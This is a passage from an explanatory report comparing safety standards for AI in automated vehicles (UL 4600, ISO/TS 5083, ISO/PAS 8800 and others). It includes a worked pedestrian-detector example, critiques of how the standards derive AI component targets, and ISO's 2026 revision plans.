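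UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 also draw the boundary of the product in different places. UL 4600 includes infrastructure, services and support processes in the item under assessment if they materially affect its safety. ISO/TS 5083 centres on the automated driving system and has the team state, and then confirm, its assumptions about the world outside. Both approaches would catch the careless depot, which UL 4600 treats as part of the product and ISO/TS 5083 treats mostly as a condition the product depends on.

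The choice between UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 matters most at level 3, where a person must be ready to take over. UL 4600 does not cover whether that person takes over safely, although it generally covers the vehicle's part in the handover. A carmaker with a level 3 highway pilot would therefore get an incomplete safety case from UL 4600 alone. ISO/TS 5083 covers level 3 features and defines a role for the "fallback-ready user". It does not cover level 5 vehicles, which can drive anywhere, so a carmaker would use UL 4600 for those.

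ISO's free previews do not show whether ISO/TS 5083 or ISO/PAS 8800 lists UL 4600, so it is hard to tell how far ISO recognises it. Annex C of ISO/TS 5083 is a list of related standards, but the preview shows only the annex's title, and the preview of ISO/PAS 8800 ends before the bibliography. The third edition of UL 4600 could not cite the published ISO/PAS 8800, which came out 21 months later.

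A robotaxi company would probably do best to organise the work by ISO/TS 5083 and use UL 4600 to look for gaps in the resulting safety case. It would still have to choose one structure for the top level of the safety argument and map the other onto it.

### One pedestrian detector, from hazard to safety case

Suppose a company plans to run level 4 robotaxis in one district of a city at up to 50 km/h. A neural network finds pedestrians in the camera images. This example uses invented numbers to show how the documents connect.

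The work starts with the vehicle because ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis. Following ISO/TS 5083, the team defines the feature and sets a criterion of at most one serious collision per 100 million kilometres because the car failed to brake for a pedestrian. It then looks for causes, such as a broken camera chip, which falls under ISO 26262, or a working camera that misses somebody in dark clothing, which falls under ISO 21448. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* omitted ISO 21448 because its battery estimator had no complex sensors, but a robotaxi team cannot omit it.

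Next, the team has to turn the criterion into a requirement for the detector. If somebody steps into the car's path once every 1,000 kilometres, there will be 100,000 encounters in 100 million kilometres, and the car may fail in one of them. The team reserves half of this allowance for braking and other faults, which leaves one undetected pedestrian in 200,000 encounters. The team expects the car's lidar, a laser sensor, to detect 99% of the people that the camera misses, so the camera's detector may miss one pedestrian in 2,000.

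The team also requires the detector to find pedestrians at least 30 metres away, because a car that reacts within half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h.

ISO/PAS 8800 applies only from this point. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that the standard assumes someone has already broken the vehicle's risk criterion down into targets for the AI component. The team then refines the requirement using inputs listed in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), including the definition of the input space (here, the images the detector must be able to handle), safety analyses of the AI system, and insufficiencies found in operation. For example, "Find pedestrians" might become separate requirements for children, wheelchair users and people half hidden by parked vans.

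The rest of ISO/PAS 8800 produces evidence, which can support claims in a UL 4600 safety case:

| Work on the detector | Clause of ISO/PAS 8800 | Claim it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Refining requirements and the input space | 9 | The requirements match the streets where the robotaxi will drive |
| Analysing, verifying and validating the datasets | 11 | The data represent the pedestrians in the district |
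| Testing the detector alone and after integration | 12 | It misses at most one pedestrian in 2,000 |
| Analysing how errors arise | 13 | The team has found the main causes of missed pedestrians and reduced them |
| Collecting field data and re-evaluating the argument | 14 | The other claims remain true after launch |
| Checking frameworks and tools | 15 | The training software did not introduce errors that nobody noticed |

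Breaking the target down makes testing far more manageable. The team needs about 6,000 independent, representative encounters without a miss to support a limit of one miss in 2,000 with 95% confidence. Supporting the original criterion directly would take about 300 million kilometres of driving without such a collision.

Clause 8 covers how the team combines its evidence into an assurance argument, and an annex gives an example for supervised machine learning, in which a model learns from labelled data. The August 2024 draft of that annex includes "assurance claim points", which mark where the writer should justify confidence in an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. One could mark the inference from the 6,000 test encounters to real streets, since a detector that did well in summer may do worse when people wear dark winter coats.

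The finished argument then supports one branch of the vehicle's safety case. It might support the claim that the robotaxi detects pedestrians in time, which would in turn support the claim that the robotaxi is acceptably safe for passenger service in the district.

Some of the reasoning that links the car's criterion to the detector's target falls outside the detector and its assurance argument. The best example is the assumption that the lidar catches 99% of the camera's misses. If heavy rain blinds both sensors, the lidar will catch far fewer of them, and the detector can meet its target while the car exceeds the criterion. Testing the 99% figure also takes a lot of data. The team would need to see about 300 camera misses, all caught by the lidar, which means 600,000 encounters at one miss per 2,000. The vehicle's safety case has to cover the lidar figure, the brakes and whether the depot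 cleans the camera lenses.

After launch, the company can monitor this branch of the safety case with a safety performance indicator. It could measure how often the lidar finds a pedestrian the camera missed, and set the threshold at one in 2,000 encounters. If the rate rises above that, the claim about the detector is in doubt, and the team returns to Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800, which covers retraining, revalidation and redeployment. The retrained network may miss different people, so the company also has to recheck the lidar's 99% figure, even though the lidar has not changed.

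## What happens when the documents are used together, and what is missing?

Two published applications show how teams divide the work between these documents. Neither applies all five, and neither ends with a finished vehicle.

### A battery estimator under two documents

In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Martin Skoglund and colleagues at RISE, a Swedish research institute, used ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to assess a neural network that estimates how much charge is left in an electric car's battery. A wrong estimate can lead to overcharging, and in the worst case the battery overheats uncontrollably.

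A "safety cage" separates the work under ISO 26262 from the work under ISO/PAS 8800. A conventional monitor, which falls under ISO 26262, checks the battery's voltage and temperature and can block the network's output. The researchers assigned each sensor failure listed in ISO 26262 to either the monitor or the network. Some went to the network, such as an estimate stuck at 60%, which looks plausible and so may get past a monitor that only blocks dangerous values. The cage therefore reduces the work under ISO/PAS 8800 but does not remove it.

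The team then corrupted the network's inputs one bit at a time, as a hardware fault might. Faults in the voltage signal caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. When it forced bits to zero, the temperature data changed the most but the resulting estimates changed the least. An assessor therefore cannot tell how serious a fault is from the input data alone.

None of this shows that the battery is safe. The researchers used a network that another group had trained on only six discharge cycles, although overcharging happens while a battery charges. They identified underestimates as the most dangerous error, but they measured only the size of each error, not its direction. They also left evaluating the monitor to future work, so it is unclear whether the cage would catch a bad estimate.

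### A driving feature under three documents

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* covers a level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Alireza Abbaspour and three colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm used ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 to analyse the AI component that decides whether the car is on such a road.

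Under ISO 26262, the team considered what would happen if the feature switched on by mistake. It rated this event "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough, and reasoned that the driver is responsible for using the feature only where it is safe.

In its ISO 21448 analysis, the team imagined a car on an ordinary road beside a motorway. The system wrongly locates the car on the motorway and offers hands-off driving. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle. The severity and controllability ratings were the same as before, but ISO 21448 calls for a closer look at the remaining risk whenever both are above zero. One possible cause was a flaw in what the AI had learned, so the team turned to ISO/PAS 8800.

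A team that stopped after ISO 26262 might never have used ISO/PAS 8800, because it would have had no safety requirements to assign to the AI.

The Qualcomm team then wrote nine requirements. One sets a minimum accuracy of 99% and a maximum of one false classification in ten hours. These two limits are far apart. Another requirement has the component calculate a confidence score at least five times a second, which is at least 180,000 scores in ten hours. If each score counts as a classification, 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors out of 180,000.

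It is also unclear how the requirements relate to the risk for the whole car. The team gives an example target of one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 km, so 999 out of every 1,000 false classifications would have to be harmless to meet that target. The team does not calculate whether they would be, but proposes to measure the risk in testing and tighten the requirements if it is too high.

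In this exercise, the team assumed that the remaining risk was too high and did not build or test the component. The exercise showed that engineers can apply the three documents in sequence, but it did not show that any real component could meet the nine requirements.

### Who sets the target for the AI?

The missing link between the car's target and the AI's target is also the main criticism in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*. Moritz Werling of BMW and three co-authors describe the safety work behind BMW's first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They object that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the AI's targets to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, although neither standard explains how to derive them for level 3 systems.

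Under ISO 26262, engineers fix every error they find. That does not work for perception, because even a very good system will sometimes fail to detect a pedestrian 50 metres away. ISO 21448 suggests breaking down a numerical criterion for the vehicle into targets for its components, but Werling and his co-authors find it vague about how to do this.

The problem is smaller at level 2, where an attentive driver catches most failures. A carmaker might only have to show that a lane-keeping system fails no more than once in 1,000 hours, which is feasible with road tests.

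The paper presents BMW's own framework as the remedy, so the company has an interest in this argument. But BMW also used the framework to develop a car that regulators approved, so the criticism comes from people who had to solve the problem themselves.

The paper came out in March 2025, a month before ISO/TS 5083. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes ISO/TS 5083 as an overarching standard for levels 3 and 4, so the missing step would most naturally go in that standard.

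ISO's examples of numerical criteria, incident classification and collision-rate calculations address part of the criticism, because they cover setting a numerical criterion for the vehicle and checking it at the end. But ISO puts them in informative annexes, so teams don't have to follow them. None of the headings on risk criteria mentions targets for individual AI components, so a carmaker will probably still have to work out those targets itself.

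Werling and his co-authors also point out that ISO/PAS 8800 does not vary its methods with the level of danger. ISO 26262 does, using a scale from A to D. A team using ISO/PAS 8800 therefore gets less help deciding how much more thorough to be with a pedestrian detector than with a minor warning function.

### Working out the missing step

The calculation below uses invented figures. Suppose a car may cause at most one harmful event in 10 million hours by missing a pedestrian. It has 10 relevant encounters an hour, and 10% of misses lead to harm. The allowed probability of a miss is then:

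**harmful events per hour ÷ (encounters per hour × share of misses that cause harm)**

This gives 1/10,000,000 ÷ (10 × 0.1), or one miss in 10 million encounters.

Proving it is much harder. If the probability of a miss is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. To show with 95% confidence that the cars meet the target, the team therefore needs about 30 million encounters without a miss, or 3 million hours of driving. A fleet of 100 cars driving 10 hours a day would take more than eight years. If the cars missed one pedestrian, the team would need about 47 million encounters instead.

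Redundancy can make the task manageable. In the BMW paper's example, the car brakes if at least two of three channels, based on camera, radar and lidar, call for it. If the channels fail independently, each could miss about one pedestrian in 5,500 and the system would still meet the invented target above. The team could support that figure with about 16,000 encounters.

Correlated errors can invalidate this calculation. Suppose one encounter in a million happens in spray so thick that two sensors fail together. The car would then miss at least one pedestrian in a million, which is ten times the limit. A test with 16,000 encounters would probably not include any such case.

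Errors can also be correlated across encounters, because pedestrians on the same street on the same evening appear in similar light and weather. If all ten encounters in an hour succeed or fail together, they provide only as much evidence as one, and the team would need 30 million hours of driving.

Another problem is that accuracy scores for single images don't show how often a detector misses a pedestrian completely. Suppose a detector finds the pedestrian in 99% of images, and each encounter produces 90 images. If the errors are independent, it will practically never miss the same person in all 90. But if it cannot recognise people under umbrellas, the errors may all fall in the same encounters. It could then miss one pedestrian in 100 completely, which is 100,000 times the limit, and still score 99%.

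BMW's team suggests a more useful measure: the distance at which each channel detects an obstacle accurately enough. This accounts for late detections, which may still give the car time to slow down before a collision.

### Is "absence of unreasonable risk" enough?

A calculation like this covers only the harm that engineers have decided to count. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the usual definition of safety leaves too much out. Koopman helped write UL 4600, and Widen is a legal scholar at the University of Miami.

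ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 share this definition, and both count only harm to people. According to Koopman and Widen, carmakers usually apply it to one hazard at a time and call the car safe once each risk is low enough.

Their main counterexample comes from San Francisco, where the fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with emergency work. A robotaxi that cannot handle a situation may stop, which lowers its risk of a crash but can block a fire engine. Nobody showed that these incidents had injured anyone, but such delays can be fatal.

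They also give a hypothetical case in which automated driving halves the number of road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. The total risk falls, but many people would find the result unacceptable.

Koopman and Widen propose calling a system acceptable if it meets all its "safety constraints", as shown by a safety case. One constraint would normally be a limit on risk. Others could forbid the car from rolling through stop signs or shifting risk onto a vulnerable group. Koopman and Widen would also drop the phrase "in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case, because a car without a driver has to cope when it ends up outside the conditions it was designed for.

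ISO 26262 calls a risk unreasonable if it is unacceptable under "valid societal moral concepts". That could cover blocked fire engines, so one could argue that the old definition is already broad enough. Koopman and Widen reply that companies looking for cheap compliance will choose the narrowest reading. That seems right, but their own definition has a similar weakness, because someone still has to decide whose constraints count and what to do when they conflict. They describe their proposal as the start of a discussion.

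Of the documents covered here, UL 4600 comes closest to what they want. It counts damage to property and the environment as losses, and recommends adding up the risks of the whole product. The later ISO documents have moved less:

- In ISO/PAS 8800, ISO still describes the goal as a convincing claim for the "absence of unreasonable risk".
- In ISO/TS 5083, ISO limits "harm" to people's injuries and health. Its definition of "incident" is broader and includes property damage and near misses, so a blocked fire engine might count. The safety case is still tied to "a given environment".
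- In a planned specification on assessing automated driving systems after deployment, TS 25536, ISO excludes outcomes other than crashes. It also excludes ethics, which it leaves to other documents. A city could not use this method to assess blocked fire engines.

### Duplicated work and uncovered topics

In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) counted 102 standards in progress that are relevant to the safety of AI in automated driving. About a quarter came from SC 42, the subcommittee that produced ISO/IEC TR 5469. They call for committees to align these projects, but do not measure how much the projects duplicate one another.

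In the Qualcomm exercise, the team analysed the mistaken activation of hands-off driving twice, in separate tables, and gave it the same severity and controllability both times. BMW's team avoided this duplication by analysing each dangerous behaviour once, whatever its cause. Werling and his co-authors warn that overlapping standards can also leave gaps in responsibility. For example, the engineers working on ISO 26262 and those working on ISO 21448 might each assume that the other group is dealing with a noisy sensor.

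Ullrich and colleagues also found that vehicle standards covered data and the AI life cycle less than general AI standards did, and they advised vehicle engineers to use both kinds of standard. This finding is partly out of date because ISO/PAS 8800, then still a draft, covers both topics.

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) rates ISO/PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning. But it concludes that the limitations of deep neural networks are too varied for existing standards to cover fully.

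### The revision that began in 2026

ISO first planned to split ISO/PAS 8800 into two new specifications. ISO's *New work items* (2026) lists proposals for PAS 8800-1 and PAS 8800-2, both dated 10 February. ISO soon dropped both proposals, and the entry for *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* dates the decision on that part to 16 March.

ISO is now working on two International Standards instead, which, unlike a PAS, will not lapse. ISO 8800-1 will cover definitions and concepts, and ISO 8800-2 will cover general requirements.

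National copies of ISO's catalogue give different dates for the new *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* because they show different stages. The Albanian copy shows that ISO received the proposal on 3 March 2026, and the Serbian copy shows that ISO registered it as a project on 7 October 2026. The Serbian copy gives the same registration date for part 1.

The working group behind ISO/PAS 8800 is also preparing two Technical Reports, which the German standards body DIN lists as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (TR 25016) and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (TR 25026). Both projects began on 2 June 2026.

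| Project | Gap it could close | Likely limit |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 8800-1 | Conflicting terms, and perhaps the narrow definition of safety | The series covers only behaviour caused by "AI errors" |
| ISO 8800-2 | No duty to show how the AI's target follows from the vehicle's criterion, and no grading of methods by danger | Details for machine learning are left to later parts |
| TR 25016 | No worked example of breaking the criterion down | Informative only |
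| TR 25026 | Misleading accuracy scores and correlated errors | Informative only |

These are possibilities, since nothing in the scope statements or titles guarantees them. ISO 8800-2 is the most relevant to BMW's criticism, because only a requirement would oblige a carmaker to justify the AI's target. TR 25016 could then show how to do that, but its title refers to ISO/PAS 8800, so its examples may follow a text that ISO is about to replace.

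The limit on ISO 8800-1 matters for Koopman and Widen's argument because, if a robotaxi stops in front of a fire station as its designers intended, a carmaker could claim that no AI error occurred.

ISO allows 36 months for most of the other new standards in its February list. On that schedule, the two ISO 8800 standards would appear around October 2029, about a year before ISO/PAS 8800 expires.
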